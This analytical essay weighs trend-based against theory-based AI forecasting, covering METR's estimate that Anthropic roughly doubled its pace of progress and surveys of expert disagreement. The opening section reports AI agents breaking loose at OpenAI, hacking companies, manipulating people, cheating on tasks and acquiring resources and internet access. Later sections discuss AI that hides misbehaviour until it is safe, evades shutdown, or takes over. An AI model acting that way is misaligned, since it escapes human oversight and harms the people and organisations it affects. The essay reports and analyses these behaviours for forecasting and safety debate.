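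On the book's first anniversary, 16 September 2026, Yudkowsky and Soares looked back with Duncan Sabien in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Their evidence is mostly about how AI agents behaved. They write that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon reached the internet. By July agents were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident involving Anthropic, agents manipulated people. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access. They argued, put pressure on one another and chose leaders.

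The theory had led people to expect much of this. *The Problem* said in advance that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, and very likely the wrong ones. An agent that seeks more resources when given a hard task is behaving as Omohundro said in 2008 that a chess program would. Anyone who expected trained models only to answer questions would have been badly surprised. But *The Problem* made its claims about superintelligence, which these agents were not, and cheating on tests has a more ordinary explanation, which is that training rewards whatever passes. Christiano had also warned in 2019 that AI might learn to satisfy the measures it is judged by instead of its users, and might come to seek influence. The events of 2026 therefore support both the theory and Christiano's view over the view that no such trouble would occur, but they give much less reason to prefer one of the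 two over the other.

If anything, the way the trouble arrived fits Christiano's view better. Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that an AI has good reason to behave well until it can hide everything it does. These agents misbehaved while they were still weak enough for people to catch and shut down. Yudkowsky could plausibly reply that they were not yet capable enough to wait for a better moment, but that would mean dangerous behaviour is developing in stages that people can observe. People did not notice it very quickly, though. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI did not give even a partial account until the end of July, and the public learned in August that the trouble had been much worse than the first reports implied.

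According to the theory, abilities also spread from one field to another. *AI 2027* predicted that in late 2025, training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker. FutureSearch (2026) compares that prediction with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The predicted date was a few months too early, but the mechanism was right. Hacking is close to programming, though, so this is a shorter leap than from making handaxes to building nuclear power stations.

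Nardo concludes that people who took trend lines seriously predicted capabilities well, and that people who reasoned from concepts predicted misalignment well. Good evidence supports the first claim. The second fairly describes who was worried and why, but nearly all the successful predictions on Nardo's list are about capabilities, and nobody seems to have kept a comparable list of dated predictions about misalignment.

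### The record so far

| Prediction | Method | Date made | Outcome | How far it separates the methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins Olympiad gold by 2025: Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16% | Judgement, with almost no trend to extend | 2021–22 | Gold in July 2025 | Hardly at all |
| About 50% on MATH by June 2025 | Professional forecasters' judgement | 2021 | Reached in June 2022 | Little; a warning about cautious forecasts |
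| Olympiad gold in 2035 (superforecasters) or 2030 (experts) | Base rates and judgement | 2022 | 2025 | Somewhat, against base rates |
| Transformative AI by about 2040 | Cotra's model, revised after discussion | 2022 | Unsettled | Little |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | Mostly trends, one year at a time | 2021 | Technology largely right, politics largely wrong | Somewhat, for trends on pace |
| *AI 2027*'s figures for 2025 | Mostly trends | 2025 | About 65%, later 75%, of the predicted pace | Little; the theory applies from 2027 |
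| Training in coding also produces good hackers | Theory and observation | 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A little, for theory |
| A four-year doubling of world output before a one-year doubling | Trends and economics | 2018 | Open | A great deal, if it happens |
| AI moves quickly from human level to superintelligence | Theory | 2025 | Open; about two years from Olympiad silver to a published solution of a Millennium problem | Somewhat, against a jump within weeks |
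| Superintelligent AI pursues the wrong goals | Theory | 2025 | Open; weaker agents broke loose in 2026 | Little between Christiano and Yudkowsky |

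## Whether AI is speeding up its own development, and which method expected it

Good and Yudkowsky both argued that AI would one day speed up the research that produces it. For decades nobody could check this, because AI contributed almost nothing to that research. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic, a leading AI company, was now improving its models and how much of the gain came from the models themselves.

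### What METR measured at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

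The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average of benchmark scores is hard to compare across years, because old models never took the newest tests and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Epoch AI therefore estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every benchmark together, using one formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a(C − D))]

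where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose that a is 1. A model that climbs from level with a benchmark to one unit above it raises its score from 50 to 73 per cent. A model that climbs from four units above to five gains about one percentage point. Easy benchmarks therefore reveal little about further progress, and METR warns that models are increasingly close to the maximum on Anthropic's.

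METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had thus made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only errors in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models and the assumed spread of task difficulty. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

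When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and results that someone can grade. Most of the team agreed, and they would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. METR relied partly on evidence that readers cannot see. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, because it could help other developers go faster.

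Readers therefore have to trust METR on much of this. METR disclosed that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that criticizing redactions might cause METR to lose future access. But Anthropic's private estimate in August was also close to a doubling, and Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

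METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, but called this guess very uncertain. It thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident only that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers disagreed. One said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

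The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without much help from AI, so a doubling does not prove that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts at almost the same date, so the recent speed-up comes on top of the earlier one. For all developers together, the two speed-ups multiply to about 2.7 times the pace of 2022 to early 2024 (1.9 × 1.4).

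Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's estimate of AI's share, 80 per cent, is too high. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for training models. If AI lets them test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for the tests. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the growth in research effort. Applying that fraction to METR's 80 per cent gives 44 per cent, and Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

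Even if AI caused the extra spending on computing, growth from better software and growth from more chips have very different implications for a forecast. Better software provides more AI labour on the same chips, whereas someone has to pay for more chips and wait for factories to make them. The more of Anthropic's speed-up came from extra chips, the less evidence it provides about whether software alone could keep accelerating.

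### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's figure in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

In Cotra's calculation, capability grows through better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to add one unit a year. If annual growth doubles from two units to four while training compute still adds one, software must add three, triple its earlier rate. If software instead used to supply two-thirds of the growth, it must speed up 2.5 times for the total to double. Cotra allows a range of 2 to 3 because both METR's estimate and AI's share of it are uncertain.

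Cotra then assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally. If computing grows at its usual rate, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months the speed-up in labour must be about tenfold.

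This speed-up makes each person ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many people, because a team of ten does not do ten times the work of one person. Cotra compares it to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

Her figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, noting that people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

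Cotra's calculation is useful mainly for showing the direction of the effect, because each step magnifies any error in the previous one. If software and training compute used to contribute equally, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies a labour speed-up of about 2.6, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find, and its high figure of 3 implies 25. Tadepalli's objection also matters here, because if computing for experiments grew in proportion to labour, a two- to threefold gain in software progress would need only two to three times the labour.

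### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

One year's gain can't distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting speedup. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user refits METR's graph, on which AECI has recently been rising by about 29 points a year. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate, which was therefore about 15. But if the rate had stayed at 15 and a single model had landed 14 points above the old line, that year's gain would also have been 29. The next year would distinguish them, because after a one-time jump the gain would drop back to 15 points.

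Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious candidate for such a jump. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier of larger models. If its training compute was above trend, progress might slow towards its old pace as the compute used for later models returned to trend. The analysis also warns that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the jump.

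Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped only once, at Mythos. But the scores of the unreleased models that METR added kept rising faster than the old trend, so METR thought a lasting change more plausible. METR also noted that Anthropic had been rather slow before late 2025, which would make the change look larger than it is.

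A jump combined with a steeper slope also fits well. When dprkay allowed for a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times as steep as before. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised this to 1.69. Leaving out the Mythos models gave a slope of 34.8 points a year, mostly for the smaller Opus models. The Mythos slope was 27 to 29 points a year, so this difference cannot last, or the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be catching up by learning from the larger models' output. The hypothesis dprkay favours is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, although the errors are large enough that the whole pattern could be noise.

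The best reading seems to be a jump together with a steeper slope, but the jump is tiny by historical standards. Under AI Impacts' formula, even the whole year's gain is only about 0.9 years ahead of trend, while a moderate discontinuity must be at least ten years ahead.

### Who was surprised

The AI Futures Project's missed forecast reveals the most about method, because its forecasters had written down a full probability distribution less than three months before METR's report. Lifland and colleagues estimate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which is roughly 1 plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. By this measure, AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although the same team had recently graded overall progress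 as slower than the scenario.

Lifland and his colleagues considered several explanations for the miss, including wrong settings and flaws in the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion. METR's figure may also be too high. With METR's low value of 1.3, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only 1.24, which would have surprised far fewer people.

Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either. In spring 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having its employees work four times as fast. Cotra estimated that a few months later it was as useful as having them work about ten times as fast.

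Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought that people who were surprised had made a mistake earlier. People inside the companies had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work, and about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate that the speedup was at least 1.5 times. Outside forecasters had some reason to discount these claims, since companies gain from seeming to be ahead, but they seem to have discounted them too much.

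Extending AECI's earlier trend would have done no better than the model. It would have predicted a gain of about 15 points over the year, half the actual gain. Yudkowsky's theory gave a reason to expect progress to speed up, but not specifically in 2026.

### Forecasts made after the report

The AI Futures Project now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. At that point a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up AI. In August Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching that point before 2029 at 50 per cent. The team also sees a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The team checked the 2027 date in several ways.

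| What the team extended | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extra research speed-up for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |

The rough agreement is less reassuring because all three rely on about a year of data, much of it Anthropic's own. None of them allows for AI speeding up the research further, which would make the dates earlier. A slowdown in chips or funding would make them later.

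Davidson is more cautious. He thinks METR's report strongly supports an earlier date for full automation of AI research, but only moderately supports an explosion afterwards. An explosion needs a loop in which more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour produces more research, and the research produces more capable AI.

Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he did, since about two years' worth of progress on the index brought far more labour than he would have expected. He raised his estimate of the second link only slightly, because computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The third link looks a little stronger too, as some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected.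 These conclusions are connected, because anyone who doubts that AI provided much extra labour must attribute the faster progress to stronger returns to research, or to more staff and computing. Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress, but says it "could still go either way".

The change in Christiano's view is notable because he wrote the standard case for a slow takeoff. Patel (2026) interviewed him for *Paul Christiano* in mid-November, shortly after Christiano joined OpenAI's board. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that time was nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

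This need not contradict his belief in continuous progress. In 2021 he described doublings that get shorter, with one taking six months and the next taking three. If each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before it, the series ends twelve months after research productivity first doubles. If METR has measured something like that first doubling, superintelligence could arrive within a year without any break in the curve.

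Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that full automation of remote work was probably decades away. He doubted that AI systems doing research could set off an intelligence explosion by themselves, because experiments also need computing power. METR's finding counts against the strongest form of this argument but is consistent with a milder form, which Tadepalli's analysis supports.

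Naam's comparison of benchmarks with the work AI does inside companies is another reason for caution. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose results are hard to check may not have sped up at all, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. If Naam is right, this mismatch is to be expected when models improve fastest at the tasks that are easiest to grade.

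Naam's gap weakens the case for imminent automation of most jobs more than the case for faster AI research, because much of that research is writing code and running experiments with measurable results. But someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running, and METR reported in its update that month that models were weak at that kind of judgement.

### How a single field could jump

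A field that uses AI could jump even if AI itself improves smoothly. Suppose mathematicians have been solving one famous open problem a year, and AI then solves 20 in a single year. Those 20 would have taken 20 years at the old rate, so AI Impacts' formula gives a discontinuity of 19 years, which counts as moderate.

But the result depends heavily on the earlier trend. If mathematicians had been solving four such problems a year, the jump would be only four years of progress at the earlier rate. Solutions spread over a year are also not quite the single abrupt step that AI Impacts had in mind.

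Such a jump could happen without a sudden gain in mathematical ability. A problem counts only when it is completely solved, so a model's progress doesn't register until it can finish a proof, just as aeroplanes didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole way. AI can also attempt every open problem at once, whereas each mathematician works on a few. The rate of solutions might therefore fall once AI had solved the problems within its reach.

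### Intermediate stages, and who could see them

AI Impacts had argued, correctly, that feedback loops are common and rarely come to dominate the world, but that gave little reason to expect the one in which AI speeds up its own development. Yudkowsky and the modellers who followed him were right to single out this loop. Its development so far, though, better fits Christiano's prediction that AI mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it.

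In a 2025 trial, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower. By the following February, METR (2026) thought newer tools probably made them faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers was contributing eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

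Yudkowsky's "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern made slow, steady self-improvement seem unlikely. Claude still depends on people for the most important parts of AI development, so nobody has yet tested his claims about a system that improves itself alone. But his account gave little reason to expect a long period in which people and AI together make progress about twice as fast, which might be the most useful time to learn how to handle what follows.

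It is useful only if people outside the companies can see what is happening, and in 2026 they saw it late. In May, METR complained that Anthropic's case for low risk overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI fully automated research. Anthropic's public risk report in August, as Brinsa recounts, described a substantial gain from AI but put it below a doubling. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low. But it found it plausible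 that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, nearly four months before the public could read about it.

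## Why researchers give the two methods different weight

Three weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, Kokotajlo and Erdil met on a podcast to discuss how soon AI might take over its own development. Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50 per cent, while Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10 to 20 per cent (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil said the evidence could not support high confidence that a feedback loop would keep running on a fixed stock of chips. Both men know the evidence well, but they disagree about how much anyone can conclude from it.

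Soares noticed the same thing in 2021, when he called the question of which conclusions an observation permits a "meta-crux" between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Soon afterward in their transcript, the two drew different lessons from the pandemic. US regulators had stopped hospitals from using their own Covid tests, and Yudkowsky expected governments to handle AI about as badly. Ngo replied that one could equally conclude that governments will restrict a new technology at colossal expense to avoid a small risk. He was suggesting that Yudkowsky had picked the gloomy reading, not making a prediction. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo's rule did not fit the ban on the tests. They had no agreed way to decide which lesson would apply to AI.

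### Eight weeks of argument

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts argued for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments. Neither side changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, as described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues).

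Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were subject experts. The eleven worried participants were all experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

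| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, last forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| World output grows by more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| By 2030, testers find that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% |
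| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to growing attention to AI from politicians and the public rather than to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain their disagreement.

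The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that events would mostly settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find the dangerous abilities listed in the table's fifth row. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

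The sceptics said that real demonstrations would sway them more than arguments. But one sceptic, under the pseudonym Flint, would have raised their estimate only from 1.1 to 1.3 per cent if testers found those abilities. Riley, a worried participant, would have gone from 30 to 35 per cent, which would have left the two further apart. The agents that broke loose at OpenAI in 2026 are probably the closest so far to such a demonstration, and on these numbers they should have barely changed Flint's estimate.

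The forecasts of economic growth come closest to the dispute over takeoff. Every sceptic gave very fast growth a lower chance than any worried participant did. But ten participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought that AI useful enough to produce such growth would have to be fairly controllable, while others thought the growth would be a sign of more dangerous AI to come.

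Rosenberg and colleagues found that longer-term expectations explained more of the gap. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries more to displace people. The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried participants pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out humans after hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans would survive alongside machines cleverer than them.

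One participant noticed that both sides multiplied probabilities, but for opposite outcomes. Suppose that five things must all happen for humanity to die out, each with a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it. The chance of extinction is then

0.7⁵ ≈ 17 per cent

If instead five things must all go right for humanity to survive, with the same chances, the probability of survival is 17 per cent and that of extinction is 83 per cent. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on which outcome a person treats as the default. That is largely a choice of reference class.

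The groups also trusted different people. The typical sceptic would have learned most from whether other superforecasters became worried about AI. For the typical worried participant, the second most informative question was whether alignment researchers would change their minds, but the typical sceptic would have learned nothing from the answer.

The institute picked its 22 participants because they disagreed, so they cannot represent everyone who studies AI, and some of their forecasts were unstable. The worried group was asked what they would conclude if AI killed growing numbers of people in two incidents, and their typical answer changed from more worried to less worried when they spent an hour on the question instead of ten minutes. Other such projects have also left minds unchanged. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked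 with their opponents, about 34 per cent reported that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent that they had not, and 41 per cent that it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the institute's participants mostly had only one another's arguments to consider.

### Known facts and new predictions

Ngo wanted advance predictions from Yudkowsky's theory of minds, while Yudkowsky thought that facts people already knew should count as evidence too. In principle Yudkowsky is right, because a fact that a theory really implies supports it equally whether people learned it before or after the theory. Asking for advance predictions is still a sensible precaution for people, though a perfect reasoner would not need it.

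Yudkowsky compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who guesses which way is north and walks that way, less confidently than with a map, without calling for a well-tested theory of forests. Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so the weaknesses of the theory that implied they were lost mattered a good deal.

If a general trust in theory explained the worried group's forecasts, the same people should also rely on long theoretical arguments in other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute did not test this in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In the replies, one reader wondered whether the worried group made an exception for AI. Another suggested that the group had to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it. That would explain the link between worry and theory without assuming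 a difference in temperament. A third reader accepted this but pointed out that it does not make long arguments about the future any more reliable.

### Experience with simple ideas

Yudkowsky's own explanation was that most people he argued with had never discovered a simple pattern and then used it to get right answers in unfamiliar cases. He feared that his claims sounded to them like the slogan that capitalism causes every problem in the world, which people can stretch to cover anything. He thought a few dozen exercises might convey what he meant. In each, someone would look at choices that supposedly break the rules of expected utility and work out how to take the chooser's money.

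Thornley has since done something close to that exercise and arrived at an agent that has incomplete preferences and still keeps its money, so practice with the theory does not always lead people to Yudkowsky's conclusions. Experience can also make people less willing to rely on theory. One of the institute's sceptics had spent enough time on thought experiments at college to distrust them, and several others had seen many confident stories about technology turn out to be wrong.

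Ngo's account was similar but more neutral. In a discussion that MIRI opened in February 2022, a commenter quoted his view that he and Yudkowsky had "different underlying attitudes towards high-level abstractions", which are hard to pin down. Ngo suggested that critics try to adopt Yudkowsky's outlook until they could reach his conclusions themselves, and then look for more concrete points to dispute. In the same discussion, Christiano described his own method as imagining many random versions of the future and starting again whenever one was inconsistent. He distrusted neat stories that fit everything. He thought Yudkowsky relied on strong regularities that should hold in every version.

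Ngo also remarked there that someone who is overconfident about a subject gets much the same impression of other people as someone who does know it better than they do. Yudkowsky's impression that his critics lack some experience is therefore weak evidence that they do.

### How unusual a subject intelligence is

Some researchers see intelligence as one more technology and think the record of past technologies applies to it. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence has hidden machinery, and that people expect smooth progress only because they cannot see it. In a later conversation with Ngo, he compared them to someone who has never opened a watch and might think its two hands move independently, when a single mechanism drives both. He expected the history of AI to contain strange thresholds, as human history does, and thought that almost any detailed knowledge of how minds work would move people towards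 his view.

Ngo's experience gives that claim mixed support. When he studied how humans overtook chimpanzees, he moved away from Yudkowsky's view, because the rise of culture seemed to explain much of the jump. He also argued that people would do whatever early AI could not, which should make its effects more gradual. But after he and Yudkowsky discussed what inventing nanotechnology would take, he became more sympathetic to the idea of a sharp jump, though he also came to expect it later.

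Yudkowsky also believed that a consistent account of how a machine works will always give a less hopeful forecast than a list of desirable features that someone has combined freely. The commenter who had quoted Ngo illustrated this with whole numbers. Half are even and half are odd, so anyone who treats the two properties as independent will expect a quarter of all numbers to be both, when none are. Shah replied with an example of the opposite error. Half of all numbers are even and a quarter are divisible by four, so the same method predicts that an eighth are both, when a quarter are. Ignoring the connections between features can therefore make a forecast too high or too low. To show that it makes people too hopeful, Yudkowsky needs evidence that they mostly combine features that exclude one another.

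AI's success in mathematics does little to settle how special intelligence is. In 2021 Ngo predicted that AI could master mathematics, like Go, with fairly shallow thinking. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics probably required less depth than science, though perhaps more than Go. When an AI system solved a Millennium problem in 2026, the result fitted both views, and nobody has a way to measure how deep the system's thinking was.

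### False alarms and missed ones

People may also differ because they fear different mistakes. If a sudden jump would do a hundred times as much damage as preparing for it would cost, and preparation works, preparing makes sense once the chance passes 1 per cent. Someone who thinks preparation is expensive or unlikely to work will want a higher probability before preparing. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, separates moral premises from factual and causal ones. A disagreement about acceptable costs is partly moral, and it need not affect anyone's estimate of what will happen.

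In the institute's study, the disagreement over probabilities mostly did not extend to whether the risk was serious. Many sceptics thought their own low forecasts were worryingly high, and one said that governments should respond in the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance. In the podcast, Kokotajlo and Erdil also agreed that either man's probability was high enough for the world to need a serious plan, although Erdil thought it too early to pause AI development.

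What forecasters stand to gain or lose can still influence their forecasts indirectly. One of the institute's readers observed that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which gives them a motive to believe it. The reader thought superforecasters had less to lose by changing their minds, but a forecaster whose reputation depends on sober judgment has some reason to avoid an alarming forecast. No one has measured either effect.

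### How far evidence should move people

Even people who agree on how strong a piece of evidence is can go on disagreeing for a long time. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the theory is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose one forecaster gives Yudkowsky's theory of minds a 20 per cent chance of being right and another gives it 80 per cent. Both then see a result that is twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. The first forecaster's probability rises to 33 per cent (odds of 1:4 become 2:4) and the second's to 89 per cent (4:1 becomes 8:1). The first forecaster would need four independent results of this strength to go from 20 to 80 per cent, because the odds must grow sixteenfold.

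Now add a doubt about whether such results bear on the theory at all. The systems may be too weak, or of the wrong kind. Suppose that a third forecaster also starts at 20 per cent but gives a 90 per cent chance that the results are irrelevant, in which case each was equally likely either way. After n results in the theory's favour, this forecaster's odds have grown by a factor of

0.9 + 0.1 × 2ⁿ

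| Favourable results | Starts at 20%, no doubt | Starts at 20%, with doubt | Starts at 80%, no doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 33% | 22% | 89% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 94% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 97% |
| 4 | 80% | 38% | 98% |
| 8 | 98% | 87% | Over 99% |

The doubter's confidence barely rises at first and takes eight results to pass 80 per cent. A long run of successes eventually reduces the doubt, because it would be a strange coincidence if the results were irrelevant.

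Evidence that a theory of minds is correct does not remove doubt about whether the theory covers what will determine how AI develops. A person might become certain that Yudkowsky is right about minds and still see an even chance that something else will determine AI's development, as computing power did after 2008. If a jump is certain when the theory applies and impossible when it doesn't, that person's forecast of a jump cannot exceed 50 per cent, however well the theory explains minds.

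Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational people who began with the same beliefs, and who each knew the other's conclusions, could not disagree. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of shared starting beliefs is problematic. The institute's groups did not start with the same beliefs. It would take nearly eight results of the strength shown in the table to move the typical sceptic's last forecast to the typical worried participant's, but only two or three to move Erdil from 10 or 20 per cent to 50.

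Results that strong are rare, because the two methods often make similar predictions until a jump happens. Even the Olympiad bet, with its ratio of two, tested guesses rather than theories. Mowshowitz found that many sceptics remained after METR's report, and the shortage of strong results helps explain why. A doubling in the pace of progress is much more surprising to someone who expected a constant pace than to someone who expected gradual acceleration.

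### Using both methods

The most direct way to combine the methods is to give each a weight. Suppose that a theory implies a 60 per cent chance of a jump within some period and base rates imply 5 per cent. Someone who gives the theory a weight of 30 per cent gets

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5 per cent

The answer falls to 10.5 with a weight of 10 per cent and rises to 43.5 with a weight of 70 per cent. The calculation makes the disagreement explicit, but the answer depends mostly on the weight, which is the number in dispute. A forecaster can update the weights as results come in, using the same rule as for the odds above, but the weights will hardly change while both methods predict the same things.

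Averaging the two forecasts can also produce a date that is unlikely under both methods. If one method gives 2028 and the other 2040, the average is 2034, and a company or government that plans for that year could be six years late if the earlier date is right. It is safer to keep both dates and ask which plans would work in either case.

A single average also looks more precise than the knowledge behind it. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites philosophers who would instead describe a disagreement among experts with a set of probabilities. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Reporting both figures separates what people know from what they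 cannot rule out. But a range can be too wide to guide a decision, and someone still has to choose its ends.

The other approach is to use each method for a different question. Researchers can use trends to forecast the pace of progress over the next year or two, and theory to suggest what could break the trend and what to measure for early warning. Fermi combined theory and measurement in this way at Chicago. With this approach, researchers don't have to decide how much weight to give each method. It also fits the record since 2021, as trends have predicted the pace fairly well.

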